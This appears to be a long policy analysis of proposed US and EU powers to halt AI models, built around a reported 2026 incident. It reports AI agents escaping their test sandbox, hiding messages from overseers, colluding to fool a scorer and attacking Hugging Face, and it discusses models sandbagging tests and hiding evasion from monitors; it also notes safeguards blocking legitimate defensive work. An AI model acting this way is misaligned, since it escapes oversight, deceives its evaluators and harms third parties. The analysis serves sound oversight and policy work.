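Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

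- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission or getting access to its own weights

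Only the second requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is so broad that its wording might cover an AI agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

In another way the power is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, because it applies only after an incident has happened. The Secretary could not act on evidence that a model would help someone build a weapon. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have counted as an incident, since the model was doing what a person had asked.

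It is also unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by ending the exception once a system leaves its test environment.

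The bill covers systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A start-up with one very capable model but less revenue would be exempt, although CISA would have to update these definitions every year.

The company gets no hearing before an order. Afterwards, the steps are quick:

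1. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify this, for example by inspection.
2. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Asking does not suspend the order.
3. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
4. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of its date.

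Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that uses all its time to ask for reconsideration gets an answer, or a deemed denial, by day seven. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it might wait 45 days and never reach a judge. The Kill Switch Act does not appear to require such a request, so a company could perhaps sue on the first day. The bill has no special rule on court stays, so the court would presumably apply the ordinary *Nken* test.

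The bill is much weaker on how an order ends. It sets no expiry date for orders, no criteria for lifting them and no duty to review them. A company that fixed the fault in the fourth month, after its time to sue had run out, would have to ask the department again and perhaps sue if it refused. The report to Congress has no deadline either. The bill also provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

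Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. There are no criminal penalties.

Sensibly, the department must consider milder steps when it writes its rules on shutdown capability, including slowing a model down, disabling a single capability, or moving a service that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Going back to an earlier version got most of the A320s flying again within hours, but it would help less with an AI model if the earlier version had the same flaw.

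Several AI-safety groups, including ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, back the bill, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Hashim and Irwin, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), still expected none of the AI bills to pass that year.

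### Leaving the decision to the company, or to a judge

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but Kennedy said the companies would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On that account, the bill would create no emergency order. The switch would help a company that had lost control of its own model and wanted to stop it, but it would not help if officials thought a model was unsafe and the company disagreed, as happened with Fable 5.

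On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul thought such an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Few senators expected any AI bill to move that month. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

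Other senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would have a federal judge decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the judge with a detailed case that the model was dangerous, and could not simply rely on an independent evaluator's conclusion. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI-safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available, as Hashim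 reports. The judge would still hear about that danger, because the department would have to prove it, but the draft would explicitly require the judge to consider only the harm of blocking the model.

The company's wish for this is understandable, since such a procedure would have required Lutnick to show a judge his evidence about Fable 5 before anyone lost access. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted, but thinks the proposal would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

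The main question is how fast a court can act. Federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day or so when the evidence is simple, but evidence about a model's abilities rarely is. Judge Lin took 17 days to rule on Anthropic's request against the Pentagon. If a developer was about to publish a model's weights, a similar wait could make the case pointless.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs described its halting power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promises due process and civil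 penalties.

The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills, ahead of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts.

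Their main complaint is that the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have few of the standards or evaluators that could show whether it needed stopping. The evidence would have to come from companies, outside researchers or competitors, much as the Fable 5 order began with a report from Amazon.

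There is a reasonable case for Congress creating the emergency order before the standards, because standards take time to write and an official who faces an urgent danger next spring will need some legal power. But the rules on evidence and hearings would then matter even more, because nothing else in the law would yet limit a hasty Secretary.

### When the developer has to ask first

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would go further with the MONITOR Act. The bill would require approval before a company can release an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a similar organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72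 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

If the law relies on emergency orders, a model stays available until an official acts, so a slow or understaffed agency puts the public at risk. A licence requirement keeps the model off the market until an official approves it, so the same slowness costs the developer money instead. The developer, who knows far more about the model than the government does, also has to produce evidence in its favour, so the government no longer has to gather evidence against it in a hurry.

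This protects against irreversible mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it also makes favouritism easier to hide. An official who wants to punish a company can delay its application instead of issuing an order that a court could review. The company could sue over the delay, but courts tend to give agencies a lot of time unless the statute sets a deadline.

A licensing law therefore needs a rule for what happens if the regulator does not respond. If FDA does not respond, American drug law lets a trial begin but does not let a finished drug go on sale. An overworked regulator could let a dangerous model through if silence counted as approval. If it counted as refusal, companies would wait, and the regulator would face less pressure to hire enough staff.

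There would at least be few applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a related blueprint, whose requirement for assessments would be binding only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. The paper suggests that, with roughly five leading laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry.

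Advance approval would not remove the need for emergency orders. The FDA had approved phenformin, and the government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to suspend a licence must normally first give the holder written notice and a chance to put things right, but it can skip both when public health or safety requires it.

Free-speech law may be a bigger obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, but that restricting open releases or access through an interface would still be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts usually reject. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must quickly either grant a licence or go to court and prove its case. If judges treated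 models like films, a scheme like Anthropic's would be much safer in court than one like Schiff's. The government would argue that a cyberattack by a model is conduct, and that a law aimed at such conduct is not censorship.

Trump's executive order rules out a mandatory licence, but Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

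### California and the other states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. These laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 California turned to proposals that include emergency shutdowns.

A shutdown order from California could have national effects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and an order against developing a model or using it internally in the state would affect everybody. If an order covered only use by a state's residents, a company could probably block them without switching the model off everywhere, since it can work out roughly where its users are, which is easier than checking their nationality.

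Several authorities could then have the power to halt the same model, each with its own hearing and court. The new federal bills would allow this because the SAFE and MONITOR Acts and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. After criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

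### The European Union's Article 93

Only the European Commission enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date these enforcement powers begin. The amendments the EU agreed in 2026 mainly postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems and appear to have left that date unchanged.

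Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated" concern about that risk. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the measure only has to be necessary and appropriate, and no emergency is required. The article sets no limit on how long a measure lasts and does not mention the developer's internal use of the model.

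The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue first and make the provider's promises binding. Anthropic made its commitments to Lutnick in a similar bargain, but without a statutory procedure.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. A court would therefore probably treat a request as a binding act that the provider can challenge.

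The provider has two months, plus 10 days under the court's rules to allow for distance, to challenge the measure in the EU's General Court. Under the EU's founding treaties, bringing a case does not suspend the measure. The court can suspend it if the provider has a plausible case and urgently needs relief to avoid serious and irreparable harm. It has usually counted financial loss as irreparable only when the company might not survive, so a large developer would find it difficult to get a suspension, although a smaller one might. The AI Act does not provide compensation for a mistaken measure, so the provider would have to claim damages under the treaties, which usually requires a serious breach of EU law.

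### Who can stop a model

| Proposal or power | Who can stop a model | On what ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; Trahan has proposed a revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident, outside testing | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Paul blocked fast passage |
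| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof that the model is dangerous | Anthropic has promised changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptably dangerous release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | The approving regulator | The model lacks approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | In force |

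### Would these powers end openly published models?

Many researchers and small companies depend on models whose weights anyone can download. They object that a developer cannot promise to shut down a model that thousands of strangers are running on their own computers. If the law requires that promise, the developer can comply only by never publishing the weights.

Lieu says the Kill Switch Act, as currently written, would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill's text mostly supports this, because it covers companies that provide models through a hosted service or something similar. But when CISA updates the definitions each year, it must consider how developers make weights available, so a later rule could cover open models. Lieu has also left open the possibility of adding them to an alert system.

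Lawmakers can also limit the duty to copies that the developer controls, as California's SB 1047 did before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An emergency order alone poses little threat to open publication, since it can at most delay a release.

The objection is much stronger against a licence. A regulator can approve a hosted model provisionally and withdraw the approval later, but it would have to be confident about published weights from the start. It would probably refuse or delay open releases more often than hosted ones, and developers without large legal teams might stop applying. Supporters of licensing can reply that an irreversible release deserves a harder test. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this view, since it exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

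Exempting open models altogether would leave a large gap. American officials have been debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which are quickly catching up with the leading American ones. Even without an exemption, the government could do little more than order American cloud companies to stop hosting such a model.

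## Triggers, scope and duration for a model halt

A law that lets the government halt a model must specify what triggers a halt, how much it covers and when it ends. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for testing different rules, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of it. None of the American bills was law, so OpenAI decided for itself what to stop.

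### What people knew in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, without safeguards that its public models carry. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, shared methods of cheating on the test and got online. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

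Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get online and leave each other messages | One internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the message board | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
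| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents crash an internal service | Security leaders, who don't know about the messages |
| 8 July | Tests have resumed, and agents set up a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were |
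| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing on the incident by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

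An official with every power in the FRONTIER Act could therefore have done very little to stop the attack. Until 20 July nobody knew which company to send an order to, and by then the agents had been out of Hugging Face for a week. An order could only have governed later decisions, such as whether OpenAI could restart the tests. OpenAI's own staff had three earlier chances to stop, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but different teams had different parts of the information.

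Existing laws did not help either. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law covers only certain harms and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never put on the market (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also exempts testing, and Tom's Hardware reads it as ruling out an order after an identical event.

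These exceptions are sensible because developers should deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and a law that penalised them for finding it would discourage them from looking.

### Could a halt be automatic?

Trading stops automatically when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, because the index is public, changes every second and leaves little to argue about. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper, proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Automated thresholds would detect signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents, and the response could range from slowing down a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem. Such triggers seem feasible where one operator can see every transaction, but a developer's private tests produce no public record.

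A confirmed escape from a test environment is the signal that best fits the July attack. It is a fairly clear event, but only the developer can see it, and developers could dispute what counts as an escape. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, and presumably no one would want that to halt the model. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

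The trigger might also fire often. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI in November. Probably not all of them were escapes, but even a fraction would mean many halts. A developer could avoid halts by giving its agents internet access from the start, so that there was nothing to escape from, or by watching them less closely. Less monitoring would be worse, because the automatic halt would then have made testing more dangerous.

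Stolen weights are harder to explain away, but thieves try to avoid detection, so a company might not discover a theft for months, if ever. A halt would also do little good by then, because switching off the developer's service does not recover the weights. It would make more sense to stop the developer from training a stronger model until it had fixed its security. A company that feared such an order might call a theft "unauthorised access" and be slow to investigate whether anyone had copied the files.

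A score on a dangerous-capability test looks most like a stock index because it is a number, but the developer usually runs the test and chooses the tools, time limit and safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of trying to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could test a model with such safeguards and run it internally without them.

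Computing power is easier to measure continuously. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using supply controls, or the hardware itself, to stop large data centres from running beyond preset limits without authorisation. This could work for training runs, but it would probably have missed the July attack, because that happened while OpenAI was testing models and the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model will do with it.

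Automatic pauses look much more promising inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's monitors now page staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns to be fully automatic in severe cases. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it had improved those monitors with hindsight.

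A developer that pauses a model because of a false alarm loses a few hours of computing, much as a 15-minute trading halt does little harm to most traders. Congress could require every developer to have a rule for pausing when its alarms go off, and let inspectors check the logs. The government would then need emergency orders mainly for developers that ignored their own alarms.

### When someone has to judge

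Officials who suspend medicines or ground aircraft have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act. In July there was quite good evidence that OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, but weaker evidence of how much harm they might do next. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to argue that another escape could foreseeably cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face lost credentials and some internal data, so the argument would have rested on what the agents could have done to a hospital or a bank.

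Developers have written their own thresholds, which have proved easy to dispute. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines a "critical" level of hacking ability and promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several safety experts thought the July models had reached it (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But the definition covers flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not say whether they did.

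The company faced the same question with Astra, its next model. On 7 August it announced that, based on its tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical abilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and called it the first model to receive that label. Even with complete access to the model, the company needed 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to yes. A government that waited for the second answer would usually be late. One that acted on the first would halt more models that turned out to be safe, but "cannot rule out" is probably the better standard for a short provisional order.

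Other developers' policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one that promises to "pause development when necessary" without explaining what would make it necessary. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), on emergency planning in China, recommends that developers announce in advance which tests they will run, which results would trigger a heightened response and what they would then do. An official would still have to judge the results, but the developer could not move the threshold after seeing them.

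Inspectors also need time and access. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident like this one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. For METR's own narrow study with Redwood, OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning, but limited the investigation almost entirely to one week in July. OpenAI also excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate, which a regulator would need to ask when deciding whether to lift a halt.

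### How far to trust the tests

Both kinds of trigger depend on tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, a problem crash investigators do not face. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The report warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until people are using the model. Training a model not to evade oversight has reduced evasion but not eliminated it, and penalising evasion can teach the model to hide it from monitors.

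The models in those experiments were told about the restrictions, so the results don't show how often a model would hold back unprompted. But a threshold written into federal law would be public, and would presumably appear in the text used to train later models.

People can also deliberately make a model underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that measured models on a standard multiple-choice exam, then instructed them to reach particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible, so the most capable systems may be the easiest to disguise. An inspector who receives only the final score could not tell whether a dishonest developer had given such an instruction, and would need to run the test independently.

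Scores can also be misleadingly high. Within four hours of starting to collaborate, OpenAI's agents found a general way to produce the answers to the hacking test without solving the problems. A trigger based on that test alone might have fired because the agents cheated. They had still shown that they could be dangerous, but the score would not have measured their ability to solve the hacking problems.

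### Scoping a halt like an aircraft directive

The A320 order of November 2025 covered aircraft with one version of a computer and told airlines how to get them flying again. An order about the July attack could have worked the same way. It could have banned tests in which powerful agents run code without monitoring, a change customers would not have noticed. It could have allowed the tests again once the developer had monitoring in place and an outside team had tried and failed to break out of the test environment.

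OpenAI itself adopted something close to this. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it became worried about Astra, it paused only the internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Later it limited who could use Astra's strongest hacking tools. The safeguards can mistake legitimate work for misuse and block it, even when the work is unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

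The Kill Switch Act would allow similarly narrow orders. The U.S. House text would require companies to be able to cut off a single account, user or pattern of use. It would also require the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Scoping an order by safeguard works better than scoping it by model name, as the July attack illustrates. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model involved that the public could use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. An order against it would have taken a product away from customers without stopping the model mainly responsible, which had no public name. OpenAI calls that model Internal Model 1, and METR and Redwood call it the "highly-persistent internal model". In July, OpenAI described it first as a pre-release model and then as an internal-only research prototype. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,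 said that the company had named two of the models in a combination of several (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

An aircraft part keeps the same number until the manufacturer changes the part, but a developer can retrain a model slightly, or give it new tools or instructions, without changing its name. It can also sell the same model under a new name. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by covering modified versions and many successors by default, which makes an order hard to evade but also very broad. An order based on a missing safeguard would avoid much of this problem, since it would apply to any version that lacked the safeguard.

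However, safeguards only help while the developer controls the computers running the model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove the monitoring, so an order conditional on monitoring has no effect on published weights. American officials also cannot inspect a foreign developer's test environment. They could require safeguards as a condition of selling to American customers, but a model being tested internally in another country could still attack an American company.

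### One firm or all of them?

A market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone at once, so nobody gains on a competitor, but a halt on one AI developer lets its rivals keep training and selling, and customers who move to a rival may not come back. After July OpenAI voluntarily paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. It described the cost and the delays to its research as significant. Companies may be increasingly unwilling to accept such costs and delays. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines.

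Halting a single firm may also penalize it for disclosing a problem. In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. When California sued, OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Attorney General Rob Bonta's answer, in effect, is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky (Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Both sides could be right, but if an official halts only the companies that report an escape, other companies have a reason not to report one.

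An industry-wide halt would remove that incentive and the competitive harm, but it would be much harder to justify because the government would be stopping companies against which it had no evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would presumably need a separate finding for each developer. The halt would also take models away from people defending against attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If an American halt had covered every leading American model, more defenders would have had to do the same.

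*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI worldwide. According to the paper, a halt might have to last for decades. That would be a long-term policy negotiated between countries, so emergency orders are of little help in working out how to run it.

Aviation suggests a more practical approach. The FAA's directives cover every operator of the affected aircraft, including airlines that have had no accidents, because the defect is in the design. Similarly, several AI developers probably ran unmonitored tests with powerful agents. The government could have sent OpenAI an immediate order and, at the same time, issued an emergency rule for every developer that ran such tests. OpenAI's rivals would have had to fix the same weakness but could have continued their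 other work.

An official also needs to be careful with tips from rival developers, which can be useful because rivals know a great deal about one another's models, but are suspect because rivals would profit from a halt.

### How long, and how often?

The older fields and the new bills give very different answers on how long an order lasts and whether officials can repeat it.

| Order | Longest first period | Renewal |
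|---|---|---|
| SEC suspension of one share | 10 business days | None for the same circumstances, since *Sloan* |
| SEC emergency order | 10 business days | Up to 30 calendar days in total |
| Grid security emergency order | 15 days | Any number, if the President justifies each in writing |
| Grid order that may conflict with environmental law | 90 days | Any number, up to 90 days each |
| FAA emergency order | No limit | Not needed |
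| FRONTIER Act provisional order | 45 days | Only if the facts are materially different |
| FRONTIER Act final order | 90 days | Any number, with a new finding each time |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | No limit | Not needed |

If the Commerce Secretary had issued an order to OpenAI on 21 July, a ten-day limit like the SEC's would have ended it in early August, about three weeks before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August (day 36). A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have lasted at most 45 days, until 4 September, leaving nine days to read the reports and write a final order. So 45 days is about long enough for a brief investigation by a cooperative company. A full investigation might well need a final order, which could have run to 3 December.

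A strict ban on repeated orders suits share suspensions, because after ten days the SEC can publish what it knows and let investors decide. It suits dangerous models less well, because a model's weights do not change with time. If nobody has fixed the problem, the model is as dangerous on day 91 as on day 90, and an order that could not continue would allow the model back into use. It is therefore reasonable for the FRONTIER Act to bar repeats of the provisional order but allow renewals of the final one.

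But the Campbell plant is now on its seventh order in a row. Requiring a new finding for each renewal achieves little if the same official can sign the same finding again. Congress could ask for more, for instance by requiring the Secretary to explain which safeguard is still missing and to respond to tests the developer has run since the last order.

Each renewal should also consider what other models can do by then. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Once they do, halting one model would protect the public much less, though its developer would lose as much as before. Lifting a halt for this reason would reward the industry for catching up with a dangerous model, but an official who ignored it could keep one company's model halted when anyone could download another that poses the same risk.

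A Secretary could use new model versions to get around the ban on repeated provisional orders. Developers release them every few months, and the Secretary could treat each one as a new activity or a material change in the facts, and so begin another 45 days without a judge. Congress could prevent that by counting a new version as the same activity unless it is dangerous in some new way.

It could also cap the number of renewals. After two or three, the Secretary would have to replace the order with an ordinary rule for every developer, much as the FAA ended the 737 MAX grounding with a directive that set out the repairs. The first company to receive an order would then no longer be the only one bound by its terms.

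## Stays, review windows and deemed denials for a model halt

If the government had halted OpenAI's tests in July 2026, the company's route to a judge would have depended on which older field's procedure Congress had copied. The table compares a typical order from each of those fields with the two orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Day 0 is the day the official issues the order.

| Order | Takes effect | Agency hearing | If the agency does not answer | Time to a court | Stay |
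|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug suspension for imminent hazard | At once, or later if the Secretary chooses | Expedited, after the order | Suspension continues | No waiting period; the phenformin ruling came on day 88 | Ordinary weighing of harms |
| SEC suspension of one share | At once | None required | Lapses after 10 business days | No waiting period, but little time for a ruling | Only if the court finds the order arbitrary or unlawful |
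| FAA grounding of an aircraft type | At once | FAA must begin a proceeding | Grounding continues | No waiting period; 60 days to file | For good cause |
| Grid emergency order | At once | Rehearing request due by day 30 | Counts as a refusal after 30 days | Day 30 at the earliest; the Campbell ruling came on day 476 | Ordinary *Nken* test |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | On receipt | Request due by day 10, decision within 30 days | Lapses by day 45 | None, except for constitutional claims | None |
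| FRONTIER Act final order | On receipt | No new hearing | Continues for up to 90 days | No waiting period; court sets a schedule within 10 days | Only if the court finds the order arbitrary or unlawful |

The FRONTIER Act's fairly short deadlines favour the developer, as does the rule that a provisional order lapses if the Secretary ignores a hearing request. But the provisional order is the only one in the table that no court can review on ordinary grounds while it lasts.

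### How long can a hearing wait?

The Constitution forbids the federal government to take property "without due process of law". Since the Chicago poultry case, courts have mostly let officials act before holding a hearing in an emergency, so later cases are largely about how soon the hearing must follow.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because such decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports and partly because he would receive back pay if he won later. The opinion gave courts three factors to weigh, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a case about a suspended campus police officer:

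- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) limited how long a state can delay review of a suspension that has already begun. New York officials suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that they could do so before a full hearing. But state law did not guarantee him a hearing before the 15 days ran out, and it gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide. A trainer could therefore serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, and the Court held that this violated due process. It saw little public benefit in delay once the suspension had begun.

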